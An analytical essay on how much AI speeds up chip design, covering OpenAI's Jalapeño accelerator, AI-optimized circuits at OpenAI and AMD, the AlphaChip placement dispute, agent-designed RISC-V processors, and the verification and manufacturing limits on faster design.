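The halving that Roach reports corresponds to the third row, which treats OpenAI as an average company. It wasn't one. A well-funded team of experts working with Broadcom would probably have been near the bottom of the usual range even without AI, so the second row is the best single guess. The first row is probably too low because it leaves out coding and verification. AI could have saved more than about four months only if this team would have been fairly ordinary without it, or if the chip was unusually difficult.

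One project can't narrow this estimate much further. No one has designed Jalapeño without AI for comparison, and AI was only one of several advantages OpenAI had during those nine months. These advantages may also have depended on each other. An expert can quickly tell whether a model's suggestion is worth pursuing, while a beginner might lose as much time on bad suggestions as the good ones save. If so, the time AI saves in chip design would depend on the team, and could be several months for OpenAI's and almost nothing for a weaker one.

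There is also a selection effect. Many companies now use AI somewhere in chip design, and a project that becomes famous for its speed is likely to have had most other things go well too. An average project using the same models would probably take longer.

The people who ran the project have been fairly careful in describing how much AI sped it up. Ho credits AI only with helping to shorten parts of the development cycle. At Hot Chips, Ho, Ravi Narayanaswami and Chris Leary presented a slide titled "AI helped us build Jalapeño faster and made it better". The evidence supports the claim that AI helped, but claims that AI halved the schedule go beyond it.

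OpenAI's second chip will be a better test of how much AI speeds up development, though AI won't be the only thing that has changed. The models are much stronger now, but the company also has a working architecture, a simulator and a team that has been through the process once, all of which should make the second design faster. If a chip of similar difficulty still takes about nine months, stronger models probably aren't removing the main delays. If it takes four or five, comparing it with the schedules of Broadcom's other customers would help to show how much of the gain came from AI, because they have the same design partner and also reuse earlier designs, but don't all have OpenAI's models.

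## Whether AI improves circuits that experts have already optimized

AI has found smaller and faster versions of circuits that experts had already worked on. OpenAI reports savings of 10–15% on parts of Jalapeño and gains of up to 14% on parts of an AMD GPU. Over a whole chip, such savings probably amount to a few percent. Most of the figures come from the companies themselves. The best-known earlier claim was that Google's AlphaChip arranges the blocks of a chip better than people do, but AlphaChip did poorly when outsiders compared it with good alternatives.

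### A task with an automatic score

Optimizing a circuit means redesigning it to use less area, time or power while keeping its function the same. Ordinary design software can estimate each new version's area and delay and check that it still behaves like the original. An AI system can therefore try thousands of versions without waiting for a person to judge them, and a bad attempt wastes only computing time.

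In the simplest carry tree for a four-column adder, one cell combines columns 0 and 1, a second brings in column 2 and a third brings in column 3. The last carry is ready only after all three have run in sequence. A designer can add a cell that combines columns 2 and 3 at the same time as the first cell combines columns 0 and 1, and the final cell then merges the two results. This increases the circuit from three cells to four but shortens its longest path from three cells to two.

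Which circuit is better depends on how much time the adder has to finish. If each cell takes 20 picoseconds, only the larger circuit is fast enough for a 50-picosecond limit, but the smaller one is also fast enough when the limit is 70.

Counting cells is also too simple a way to estimate delay, because a cell slows down when it drives more cells. *PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022) uses a formula from earlier research in which a cell's delay is 1 plus half the number of cells it drives. By that formula, the chain takes 4 units of time and the larger circuit takes 3, so the extra cell cuts the delay by 25% rather than the third estimated by counting cells.

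A 32-column adder has 465 places where a designer can include or omit a cell. That allows up to 2⁴⁶⁵ circuits, or about 10¹⁴⁰, though not all of them would work. Nobody can check them all, so designers usually used a regular pattern such as Sklansky's or searched a small part of the possible circuits.

### Nvidia's adders

Nvidia's PrefixRL learns to design adders by trial and error (reinforcement learning). It starts from a simple chain or a Sklansky adder and adds or removes one cell at a time. After each change, an open-source design tool optimizes the circuit for four different speed targets, and the system's reward is the reduction in area and delay. Training for 64-bit adders took about 500,000 steps over five days, with 192 processes running the design tool in parallel.

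The best 64-bit adders took up to 30.2% less area than earlier designs with the same delay, and 12–20% less over much of the useful delay range. For 32-bit adders, the largest saving was 16.0%, but the saving was only 2–8% for most delays.

The researchers then tested seven of the adders with a commercial design tool and an 8-nanometer process, neither of which they had used in training, and compared the results with the adders built into the tool. PrefixRL's were smaller and faster at all but the shortest delay target. This is good evidence that AI can find circuits that experts have missed, since people had been publishing better adders for about 60 years. But it covers only one kind of small circuit, and the system didn't optimize for lower power.

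In a side experiment, Roy and colleagues trained the system on the simple delay formula instead of the design tool. Its adders beat the older ones by that formula, but some of the older designs were better once the design tool had optimized all of them. Search improves whatever the score measures, so using a score that poorly reflects real performance can lead to worse circuits in practice.

### What a language model can change

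PrefixRL could only rearrange cells in one type of circuit. A language model can rewrite the RTL of almost any circuit, as Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve did for part of a TPU. It can also change decisions that synthesis software normally leaves alone, such as where the registers go. (Registers are the small stores that hold data between clock ticks.)

*OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, gives the example of a circuit that multiplies 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds up the products, the basic operation of a matrix unit. If the circuit adds the products in a chain, it does 15 additions one after another. A tree does the same number of additions in four levels, and the additions within each level run at the same time.

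The designer also has to decide how to split the work between clock cycles. Storing the 16 products takes 256 bits of registers. Storing the eight 17-bit sums after one level of addition takes 136 bits, and storing the results after two levels takes 72. Placing the registers later saves area and power, but the first stage then has to do more work in one cycle. In floating-point circuits, which round intermediate results, moving a rounding step can also change the answer.

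Moving registers also makes a circuit harder to check. When the registers stay in place, software can compare the logic between them piece by piece. Otherwise, it has to show that the old and new circuits give the same outputs for every legal sequence of inputs, including pauses and resets. Suppose a model removes a register that held a finished result while the next unit was busy. The new circuit would pass every test with a steady flow of data but overwrite a result the first time the next unit paused. Proof software would catch this error if it finished, but it sometimes runs out of time on large circuits.

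### Jalapeño's arithmetic units

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, its most detailed account of this work. For Jalapeño, the models tried different logic, moved calculations between pipeline stages, let operations share hardware and reduced the data stored between stages. The figures in the table come from 雷峰网's report and 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026).

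| Part of Jalapeño | Change in standard-cell area | Change in delay |
|---|---|---|
| One multiplier | About 15% less | One clock tick instead of two |
| One adder | About 15% less | None (two ticks) |
| Whole vector unit | About 13% less | Not given |
| Whole matrix unit | About 10% less | Not given |

These percentages cover only standard cells, the ready-made gates in the foundry's catalog, and leave out the chip's memory blocks. The savings for the two whole units are OpenAI's estimates. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI confirmed the improvements during bring-up, the first testing of the manufactured chip. That shows the changed circuits work, but the area comparison must come from design software, since OpenAI never manufactured the earlier version.

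The 10% saving matches what OpenAI showed at Hot Chips in August. ServeTheHome also noted a 56% gain over a human baseline on a 16-bit multiplier, but didn't say what was measured. It could be area multiplied by delay, since a multiplier that is 15% smaller and takes half as many ticks would be 57.5% better by that measure, but this is a guess.

The main uncertainty is how well optimized the circuits were before the models worked on them. OpenAI's engineers had been writing Jalapeño's code for only months. If the models started from the output of high-level synthesis, a good engineer might have achieved some of the 10–15% improvement by hand. Brockman's remark that the models' ideas were already on the experts' lists also suggests this.

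However, OpenAI used early models. 凤凰网 reports that the company began with GPT-4o in early 2025, and 雷峰网 names o3-mini as a model OpenAI used. Both are much weaker than OpenAI's current models, which might have found more improvements.

### What the savings mean for a whole chip

In October 2025 Brockman spoke of "massive area reductions", according to Business Insider. A 15% reduction is large for a single circuit. But if matrix units fill a third of the chip, making them 10% smaller shrinks the whole chip by about 3%, which yields about 3% more chips per wafer.

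OpenAI used the space to add more computing power instead. If the matrix units are 10% smaller, about 11% more of them fit into the same area. The extra units speed up prefill but do little for decode.

If computation per dollar doubles every two years, it improves by about 3% a month, so a single saving of 3% equals about one month of hardware progress. That is well worth having for a company that plans to install millions of chips, since it costs so little. But the pace of progress would change noticeably only with a new saving of this size every few months, and each one is harder to find than the last if the circuits keep doing the same job.

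### AMD's production designs

The work with AMD is a harder test because AMD's engineers had already spent years optimizing the circuits. 雷峰网 notes that improving such circuits by even 1–2% usually takes a lot of engineering. OpenAI's models rewrote the SystemVerilog code for important blocks of a flagship GPU, including the calculation, control and data-movement logic. They used Synopsys tools to check that each change preserved the block's behavior and to measure power, performance and area (PPA).

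OpenAI reports improvements of up to 14% in power, performance and area (PPA). AMD confirmed gains of less than 10% for important blocks of its next flagship CPU. AMD has included some of the GPU changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture and put others into the design files for later versions.

"Up to 14%" is the best result, and OpenAI hasn't published an average or broken the figure down into power, performance and area. If the figure is a product of the three, a 4.5% improvement in each would be enough to reach it. If it is an improvement in only one of them, the effect on the finished chip could be quite different. OpenAI also hasn't published the circuits or the details of the checks, and no measurements from manufactured chips are available yet.

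AMD's decision to use the changes is still the strongest evidence in OpenAI's publication. A hidden fault could force AMD to revise the chip and manufacture it again, losing months of sales, so its engineers had good reason to examine the new circuits closely. AMD also has a motive to praise OpenAI's work, because it wants to keep OpenAI as a customer, but it could have done that without putting the work into a product.

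OpenAI describes the result as about a year of engineering progress in less than five months. That would be at least 2.4 times as fast, though the comparison depends on how many people and how much computing each approach would need. OpenAI's description also implies that AMD's engineers would have made similar progress by themselves in a year. So the AMD result is better evidence that AI speeds up improvements than that it finds improvements people would miss.

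### Two small open processors

OpenAI also tested its models on PicoRV32 and Ibex, two 32-bit processor cores with public designs. Both use RISC-V, a free standard for processor instructions. In one of the tasks, the model received the existing RTL and had to make the core do more work per second. (In the other, it had to design a core from a written specification.)

An attempt scored zero if it failed the functional checks or took up more than 16 times the area of the original core. Otherwise, its score combined instructions per clock cycle, measured on programs the model hadn't seen, with a clock speed estimated by the open-source synthesis tool Yosys. OpenAI scored 9,881 runs across both tasks. At about 112,000 tokens per run, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both cores when improving existing RTL. On PicoRV32, its average was about twice that of GPT-6 Astra.

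That is a large difference between two closely related models, but the averages count failed runs as zero. A model that scores 0.4 on every run has the same average as one that scores 0.8 on half its runs and fails the rest, so GPT-6.2 Astra may be designing better circuits, making fewer mistakes or both.

The test is also weak evidence about whether AI can improve circuits that experts have already optimized. PicoRV32's designer wanted it to be small, not fast, and the rules allow an enormous increase in size in exchange for speed. An engineer with the same freedom could also make it much faster. The clock speed is an estimate made before layout, so it doesn't include the delays of the real wires. The scores are more useful for comparing models with each other than for comparing them with people.

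### AlphaChip and its critics

Before anyone used language models for chip design, the most famous AI result in the field concerned the placement of large blocks called macros. A processor may contain hundreds of macros, most of which are memories. Their positions determine the length of the wires between them, and longer wires delay signals and use more power.

Google's AlphaChip places macros one at a time on a grid, and a conventional method then positions the smaller cells around them. Producing a full layout after every attempt would take too long, so the system learns from a quick substitute score called the proxy cost, which combines estimates of wire length, density and congestion.

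In *Nature* in June 2021, the Google team reported that the method took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts on all key measures. The team also reported better results than simulated annealing, an older technique that makes random changes and gradually becomes stricter about which ones it keeps. Richard Ho, now at OpenAI, was a co-author. *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Songhori and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up that Google researchers helped to write, called the method's performance "superhuman".

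Other researchers couldn't fully check the claims because Google had not released all of the data and code. In a separate 2022 study inside Google, researchers concluded that well-implemented simulated annealing beat the method. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the missing parts and published their own comparison in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). The chip-design researcher Igor Markov then cross-checked both studies in a peer-reviewed critique and argued that the method performed worse than people, annealing and commercial software.

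Google's team answered in 2024 with an addendum in *Nature* that clarified its methods, and it released a version of AlphaChip with pre-trained weights. It also published a reply to the critics. According to Cheng and colleagues, the team objected that they had skipped pre-training, used too little computing power, stopped some training runs too early and tested on older 45- and 12-nanometer technology.

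Cheng and colleagues have since repeated the study to address these objections. They used Google's pre-trained weights, trained for twice as long as Google recommends and added designs in 7-nanometer technology. On the one test design that Google has published, their AlphaChip runs scored better than Google's own reference run, so they had probably set up AlphaChip correctly. Simulated annealing scored better than both.

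The table shows results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor with 220 macros, in 45-nanometer technology. Total lateness is the sum of the delays of all signals that arrive too late. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Wire length (Cadence = 100) | Power, watts | Total lateness, nanoseconds | Proxy cost | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 143 | 4.57 | 1,487 | 0.97 | 21,507 |
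| Simulated annealing | 125 | 4.51 | 3,013 | 0.88 | 896 |
| RePlAce, an academic tool | 116 | 4.49 | 868 | 1.15 | 0.3 |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 100 | 4.43 | 356 | 1.02 | 2.6 |
| Human expert | 112 | 4.47 | 322 | 1.26 | Under 12 hours of work |

AlphaChip's layout used 43% more wire than Cadence's and took about 8,000 times as much computing to produce. The proxy cost was also a poor predictor of the finished circuit's quality. The annealing layout had the best proxy cost but the worst timing, while the human expert's had the worst proxy cost but the best timing. Like PrefixRL with its simple formula, AlphaChip was learning from a score that didn't measure what designers want.

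AlphaChip did better in some other comparisons. Its layouts had better timing than annealing's in six of nine cases. On Ariane, a smaller processor, its timing in 45-nanometer technology was much better than Cadence's and close to the human expert's. But on the two larger designs, the human layouts were better than AlphaChip's in five of six cases.

On designs that outsiders can test, the evidence shows that AlphaChip, as Google published it, doesn't beat good commercial software in general or reliably beat experts on large designs. It's still unclear whether a newer option in Google's code, which combines AlphaChip with a conventional placement tool, would do better. Cheng and colleagues left that option out because they wanted to test the original claim. Nobody outside Google can test how well the system does on Google's own chips after training on earlier ones. Google has used AlphaChip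 in designing TPUs, which shows that its layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not that another method would have done worse.

### What a fair test needs

The AlphaChip dispute lasted years partly because the first comparison used weak baselines. A good test of a language model would start with an experienced engineer's RTL and use commercial software to search for the best settings for both the original and the model's version. Otherwise the model may get credit for an improvement that existing tools could have made. AMD's mature designs come much closer to this standard than Jalapeño's code did.

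Both sides should also get the same amount of computing, including failed attempts. This is essential for judging a method, because almost any search improves if it runs 8,000 times as long, but it matters less to a chip company. At Cheng and colleagues' prices, the BlackParrot run would cost about $2,100 with AlphaChip and $36 with annealing, both trivial beside the cost of a chip project. If a die costs $300, a 3% saving is worth $9 million over a million chips, so a company can afford to spend heavily on the search even if the method is inefficient.

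The designs should be open so that others can repeat the work, and they should be compared on a measure that isn't misleading. Itoh and Kadomoto (2026), in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, had AI agents develop a processor under human supervision. The final design does 12% more work per clock tick than NaxRiscv, a strong open core, but it uses more than twice as much logic and runs at only 130 megahertz. NaxRiscv runs at 155 megahertz on a faster grade of chip, so its published figures imply that it does slightly more work per second.

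Itoh and Kadomoto also found that short tests can lead to choosing the wrong design. One change made the processor faster over 10 rounds of a standard benchmark but required 9.98% more clock cycles over 8,000 rounds. At round 238, the part of the processor that predicts when a load from memory has to wait got stuck predicting "wait", and the waiting kept it from learning that the wait was unnecessary. The researchers caught this because they ran the design on a reprogrammable chip, which took 25 minutes, compared with almost four hours in simulation.

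The last and hardest requirement is a measurement in manufactured silicon. AMD's new chips will show whether the changed blocks work, but not how much better they are, because AMD won't sell the same chip with the old blocks. A small test chip with the old and new versions side by side could be used to measure the difference. It would cost little compared with a flagship GPU, and AMD and OpenAI already have the code for both versions.

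## Whether AI can take a chip from specification to layout

In 2026, one startup's AI agent took a small processor from a page of requirements to a finished layout in 12 hours, and another startup's AI system designed a working accelerator for robots in under two weeks. Neither startup has shown a manufactured chip, and both designs are far smaller than Jalapeño. On a large chip, most of the effort goes into finding faults before manufacture. AI can help find them too, but when one model writes both the design and its tests, the tests can repeat the design's mistakes.

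### A processor from 219 words

The most detailed account is *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), a paper from the startup Verkor about an agent that designed a RISC-V processor called VerCore. The 219-word specification required a five-stage pipeline, in which up to five instructions are in progress at once. The processor had to average no more than 1.5 clock ticks per instruction, and the target clock speed was 1.6 gigahertz. The agent also had the RISC-V manuals, a set of open-source layout tools called OpenROAD, and a RISC-V simulator called Spike.

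The agent wrote a design proposal and reviewed it by tracing instructions through the pipeline cycle by cycle. It then wrote and tested each part of the processor separately. Next, it ran whole programs on the simulated design and compared its register contents and memory accesses with Spike's.

In one program, the third result went to the wrong register. The agent wrote a script to search the recorded signals and found that, after a jump, the processor was executing an instruction it had already fetched from the old location and should have discarded.

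Once all the programs passed, the agent used timing reports from the layout tools to improve the RTL. It carried several versions through layout and then chose the fastest.

VerCore reached 1.48 gigahertz, 7.5% below the target. It scored 3,261 on CoreMark, a small standard benchmark, which Krishna and colleagues compare to an Intel Celeron from 2011. That comparison is generous, because the Celeron is a complete PC processor and VerCore's layout doesn't include caches. Per megahertz, VerCore scores about 2.2, while Itoh and Kadomoto list VexRiscv, a free core designed by people, at 2.57. The memory and compiler settings differ, so this comparison is rough. Verkor calls VerCore "Linux-capable", but the specification contains no mention of interrupts, which Linux normally needs.

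Nobody could manufacture this layout as it stands, because it uses ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometer process that no foundry runs. Kundu notes in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that Verkor tested the design only in simulation.

The 12 hours also exclude some human work. Krishna and colleagues had to learn what to ask for, because without the limit on ticks per instruction the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. The design also took many tens of billions of tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet*. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, 50 billion would cost $50,000, which is a lot for a processor this simple but very little compared with a $40 million mask set.

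### OpenAI's test from a written specification

*OpenAI、自社AIで半導体の回路設計を改良 AMDの主力GPU設計で最大14％向上* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes a similar task in OpenAI's November publication, with a much smaller budget of about 112,000 tokens per run. Each model received written requirements for PicoRV32 or Ibex and a template showing how the core connects to the rest of the system. It had to choose the pipeline and data paths on its own. The checks and area limit were the same as in OpenAI's other task, where the models improved existing RTL.

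All five models scored higher on both cores when they started from the specification than when they improved the existing code. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged more than 0.7 on PicoRV32 and about 0.75 on Ibex. The fastest design under the same conditions scores 1.0 and a failed run scores zero, so at least 70% of its PicoRV32 designs and roughly 75% of its Ibex designs must have passed the functional checks, which is impressive for a whole processor core at this budget.

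It is less clear that designing a core is easier for these models than improving one. A model that modifies an old design has to work around its existing structure, as 雷峰网 points out, while one that starts fresh can choose a structure built for speed. OpenAI acknowledges that the new cores could also omit performance counters and extra instructions that hardly affect the score, which may explain part of the difference.

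The models didn't have to produce a layout, although OpenAI presents the work as a measure of "end to end chip design". OpenAI says a test closer to production would require the missing features, set a tighter area limit and check timing after layout.

### Designs that run on real hardware

Itoh and Kadomoto's agents turned a very simple processor into one that can start three instructions per clock cycle and run them out of order. On a reprogrammable chip, it is about 21 times as fast as the original. The researchers set the goals and suggested the main directions, including out-of-order execution, and the agents wrote the RTL and worked out the details.

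The startup Architect Labs has gone furthest towards a chip designed by AI. Its accelerator, Redwood, is for robots, drones and other devices with limited power. According to 华尔街见闻's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*, which relays the company's announcement, two human architects wrote the specification, and the AI system then produced all of the RTL, tests, proofs, firmware, drivers and kernels in under two weeks. A version called Redwood Nano runs language models such as Qwen on a reprogrammable chip at 250 megahertz.

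Architect Labs also says that if Samsung made Redwood on the same 8-nanometer process as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, it would have 1.75 times the Jetson's throughput and use about half the power. Those figures are extrapolated from the reprogrammable chip, whereas anyone can measure the Jetson's performance. *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* (Peddie, 2026) calls the project "a prototype and a projection", which seems fair.

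| Design | Human input | Tools and checks | Clock speed | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore | 219-word specification | OpenROAD; comparison with Spike | 1.48 GHz, estimated from the layout | Layout for an academic process |
| OpenAI's RISC-V cores | Requirements and a connection template | Yosys; simulation | Estimated before layout | RTL |
| Itoh and Kadomoto's core | Goals, main directions and approvals | AMD's Vivado; comparison with a software model; runs on a board | 130 MHz, measured | Reprogrammable chip |
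| Redwood | Specification by two architects | Commercial design software; simulation, proofs and real AI models | 250 MHz, measured | Reprogrammable chip |

Other startups' claims are harder to assess. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that the agent-designed processor Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple conventional core in tests before manufacture. The figure fell to 3.83 times on the 15 test programs without AI tuning, so better software probably accounts for some of the lead. Verkor has followed VerCore with an inference accelerator that its agent built in 80 hours, according to a paper cited in *CHIA* (2026).

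Itoh and Kadomoto cite ChatCPU, a 2024 project that used a language model to help design and check a RISC-V processor and reported a tape-out, the step that sends a design to a factory. So this year's agents may lack manufactured chips partly because their designs are so recent. Without those chips, though, nobody has tested the designs for faults that appear only in silicon.

### How much larger an accelerator is

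VerCore's layout is a square about as wide as a human hair, with an area of 2,809 square micrometers. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom built Jalapeño inference processor* reports that Jalapeño's main die is close to the size limit for a single exposure. That limit is about 858 square millimeters, enough for roughly 300,000 VerCores.

Comparing Jalapeño and VerCore by area exaggerates the difference in difficulty, because much of an accelerator consists of copies of the same circuits. Each of Jalapeño's 64 core slices has room for fewer than 5,000 VerCores. But an accelerator also needs parts that VerCore lacks, such as memory controllers, fast external links and a network between the cores. Many faults occur where these parts connect, even when each part works correctly on its own.

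Krishna and colleagues report that their agent handled millions of lines of code without particular difficulty. It fixed functional and timing faults in an existing 13-stage out-of-order processor much as it had in VerCore. This is encouraging, but they don't give success rates, and repairing a large design is a different task from creating one.

### Why verification takes so long

A 64-bit adder has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, so a computer testing a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years to test them all. Proof software can verify a simple adder without trying every pair, but most of a chip also stores data, so its behavior depends on earlier inputs too.

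The worst faults often appear only when several unlikely events coincide. Suppose a fault occurs only when a queue is full, a reply from memory is late and an error signal arrives, all on the same clock tick. If each of these happens independently on one tick in a thousand, they coincide about once in a billion ticks. Software that simulates 50,000 ticks a second would take about five and a half hours, on average, to produce the fault once. An emulator running at 50 megahertz would take 20 seconds. In the finished chip, running at 2 gigahertz, the fault would occur about twice a second.

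Verification teams use coverage to decide when they have tested enough. Code coverage is the share of the RTL that the tests have exercised, and functional coverage is the share of a list of important situations that have come up in testing. That list grows quickly, since 20 events that could interfere with each other form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Architect Labs reports more than 95% on both measures for every block of Redwood, but neither measure shows whether the list is missing an important situation.

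Formal proofs cover every legal sequence of inputs, but they can be hard to set up. 雷峰网 notes that some combinations of register values can never occur after a proper reset. For example, a counter that runs from 0 to 9 needs four bits, which could also hold 10 to 15. If proof software includes those values, it may report a fault that can't happen, so an engineer or an AI model first has to prove that the counter never reaches them, and a large block has thousands of register bits.

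AI can write tests and trace failures much faster than people can, but the simulations take just as long. Itoh and Kadomoto's agents tried 29 versions and ran at least 115 simulations to find three improvements. Architect Labs says it can regenerate and recheck Redwood within 48 hours of a change to the specification, except for whole-chip runs, which take as long as the design software needs. This exception would matter much more for a chip as large as Jalapeño.

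Verification also limits the overall gain in speed. If it takes 60% of an 18-month project and AI does everything else instantly, the project still takes almost 11 months, which is only 1.7 times as fast. Krishna and colleagues similarly argue that agents have to handle the whole process to make a large difference.

### What a missed fault costs

Most chip designs still go to the factory with problems that require a second version. In a 2024 survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, 14% of ASIC projects succeeded with their first silicon, down from 24% two years earlier, and 75% finished late. Siemens sells verification software, so it has an interest in publicizing these numbers, but SemiAnalysis analysts have also observed that the first version rarely goes into production.

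Multiplying the chance of a respin by its length gives a simple estimate of the expected delay. The table uses the midpoints of the usual estimates for a respin, nine months and $75 million, and ignores the chance of a second respin.

| Chance of a respin | Expected delay | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.3 months | $19 million |
| 50% | 4.5 months | $38 million |
| 86%, as in the survey | 7.7 months | $65 million |

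Cutting the chance of a respin from 50% to 25% would save over two months on average, nearly as much as the three months that AI probably saved in designing Jalapeño. But if AI gets a chip to tape-out three months sooner and the rush raises the chance of a respin from 50% to 70%, the expected delay grows by 1.8 months, which cancels more than half of the gain. An increase of 33 percentage points would cancel all of it.

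Individual cases vary a lot around these averages. Many companies plan for a second version from the start. A fault that customers find after the chip has shipped would cost far more than the table suggests.

### When one model writes the design and the tests

Language models can misread a specification and may repeat the mistake in the tests they write. For example, one RISC-V instruction multiplies a signed number by an unsigned one and keeps the upper half of the result. Multiplying 1 by the largest unsigned 32-bit number, 4,294,967,295, should give an upper half of zero. But the same 32 bits represent −1 when read as signed, so a circuit that treats both numbers as signed will give an upper half of all ones. If the model writes the test with the same mistake, all ones will count as correct and the circuit will pass.

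Suppose a model misreads 5% of a specification's 200 requirements. If it also writes the tests and repeats those misreadings, the tests will miss all ten mistakes. If someone else writes the tests and independently misreads 5%, the tests will miss only half a mistake on average. The real difference is probably smaller, because an ambiguous sentence can mislead every reader.

Verkor reduced this risk by using Spike, which other people had written long before, as the reference. Itoh and Kadomoto compared every completed instruction with their own Python model of the instruction set, which is a weaker safeguard if the agents also wrote that model. The risk is greater for Redwood, because one AI system produced the RTL, the test environment and the proofs. Architect Labs says it found no faults when it moved the first RTL from simulation to the reprogrammable chip. Running real language models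 on that chip is a useful independent check, though it mostly covers situations that come up in normal use.

An independent reference is also harder to find for an accelerator than for a RISC-V processor. Ordinary software can confirm that a matrix unit multiplies correctly, but no existing program describes how a new chip's network should behave when several messages arrive at once. Someone has to write that reference from the same specification, preferably a person or a different model that hasn't seen the RTL. Krishna and colleagues suggest writing the main tests first and giving them to the agent as a target.

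A new design also has no trusted older version to compare with, so the value of a formal proof depends on the properties it covers, and a model can misread those too. Drechsler (2026) addresses this in *LLM-enabled Behavior Driven Development Workflow for Formally Verified Hardware Designs* by restricting the language of the specification. The method adapts the Gherkin style, in which each requirement has a starting condition, an event and a result. For example, "Given a full queue, when new data arrives, then the queue refuses it" leaves less room for interpretation than "the queue should handle overflow".

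With this method, language models scored 2.48 times as high on RTL correctness as with other established methods, and the properties they wrote had 2.54 times the formal coverage. Such ratios can look large when the starting point is low. An increase from 20% to 50% correct, for instance, would still leave half the designs wrong. The format also can't help if the person writing the specification forgets a requirement.

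### Benchmarks for hardware code

Scores on hardware-code benchmarks go out of date quickly. In 2025, Nvidia researchers released CVDP, a set of 783 design and verification problems. The best models at the time solved no more than 34% of the code-generation problems on the first try. Current models are far better. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on whole RISC-V cores suggest that the 2025 score is a poor guide to what AI can do now, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

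*NotSoTiny* (Kestor, 2025) criticizes older tests for being small, relying on trivial designs and weak checks, and using problems that models may have seen in training. Its benchmark instead draws on hundreds of designs from Tiny Tapeout, a project that lets hobbyists and students have small circuits manufactured. New designs are added regularly so that models can't rely on remembered answers. HPAI-BSC's *LLMs for Chip Design* lists a July 2026 edition with about 1,150 entries.

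Even a perfect score on these tests would be weak evidence about large chips. A Tiny Tapeout design is small enough for one person to understand completely, unlike a modern accelerator. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each of 100 blocks right, and its errors are independent, it has only a 37% chance of getting all 100 right. Even then, the connections between the blocks could be wrong.

### Agents from the design-software companies

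The companies that sell chip design software are building agents into their tools. Cadence's ChipStack AI Super Agent now includes an agent that writes RTL and optimizes it early in the project, according to Design & Reuse's *Cadence Expands ChipStack AI Super Agent with a New Agent*. Synopsys is working with OpenAI on GPT-Synopsys, a model that will learn to run Synopsys' tools as an expert does, read their reports and propose the next version of a circuit. In 2025, Siemens announced an AI system for its design tools. In 2023, Nvidia, which designs chips but doesn't sell design software, described ChipNeMo, a language model that answers its engineers' questions and writes scripts for design tools.

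These are the companies' own descriptions, and none measures how much faster a whole chip project becomes. The vendors do have an advantage, because they know their tools well and can see where users get stuck. According to 雷峰网, the main difficulty for GPT-Synopsys is learning from the reports which designs to abandon, since each hopeless one uses up expensive verification and layout runs.

The vendors also have a commercial reason to keep agents tied to their products. But Krishna and colleagues expect that if an agent can operate any tool, customers will be able to switch vendors more easily, and vendors will have to compete on the quality of their algorithms.

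### What engineers would still do

Verkor's founders think agents could let teams tape out the most complex chips in three to six months, compared with 18 to 36 now. Much of the gain would come from the back end. An agent could redo the layout overnight after a late change to the RTL, and a company could take several architectures to layout before choosing one.

VerCore shows that an agent can take a very small design from specification to layout. At the scale of an accelerator, the forecast requires a sixfold speedup, so all the work that AI doesn't accelerate has to fit into one-sixth of the current schedule. Verification alone now takes several times that long. It is more realistic to expect agents to shorten the back end considerably over the next few years, and whole projects to speed up by less.

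Krishna and colleagues still consider experienced architects essential. Their agent sometimes treated RTL as ordinary software, and once assumed that fewer lines of code would make a circuit faster. When it missed a timing target, it tried to rebuild the pipeline before looking for a simpler cause. It recovered because the timing reports showed that it was wrong, but a poor choice of architecture might not produce an error message.

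Stronger models will probably make fewer of these mistakes. The choice of what to build is harder to hand over to AI, because it depends on future models, customers and prices, and no tool can check it before the chip is in use. Richard Ho likewise expects people to keep making the decisions. The experiments so far fit that view. Itoh and Kadomoto's records for their three improvements include only 11 messages from a person to the lead agent, but a person proposed out-of-order execution and decided when to stop.

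## How far manufacturing, memory and power limit the gain from faster design

If AI halved the time between Jalapeño's first RTL and its tape-out, it shortened the whole project by only about a quarter. Most of the remaining time goes to making, testing and installing the chip, and AI speeds up that work much less. Making and running the chips also takes wafers, memory and electricity, which were all scarce in late 2026. Faster design therefore adds less computing power than the time saved suggests, although a better design gets more work out of the same scarce supplies.

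### A calendar for one chip

Based on reported dates, Jalapeño's schedule runs 26 months from the start of design to the first planned deployment: about four months for architecture, nine from the first RTL to tape-out, six more until the first chips arrived and seven more until deployment. The table shows how the total changes with the time from RTL to tape-out. Its last column uses April 2028, the middle of the reported period, as the date of full output.

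| Time from first RTL to tape-out | Architecture to first deployment | Architecture to full output |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months (middle of the usual range) | 35 months | 51 months |
| 12 months (best guess for this team without AI) | 29 months | 45 months |
| 9 months (as reported) | 26 months | 42 months |
| None | 17 months | 33 months |

The project ran 1.35 times as fast when compared with the 18-month baseline, but only 1.12 times as fast when compared with the 12-month baseline, which is more likely for such an experienced team. Even a model that could write, check and lay out the whole chip instantly would leave 17 months of other work, about half of the original 35.

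These results follow from Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl first applied to programs running on several processors. If one stage takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. Here p is 18/35, or 0.51, and s is 2, so the whole process becomes 1.35 times as fast. However large s gets, the speedup can't exceed 1 / (1 − p), or 2.06.

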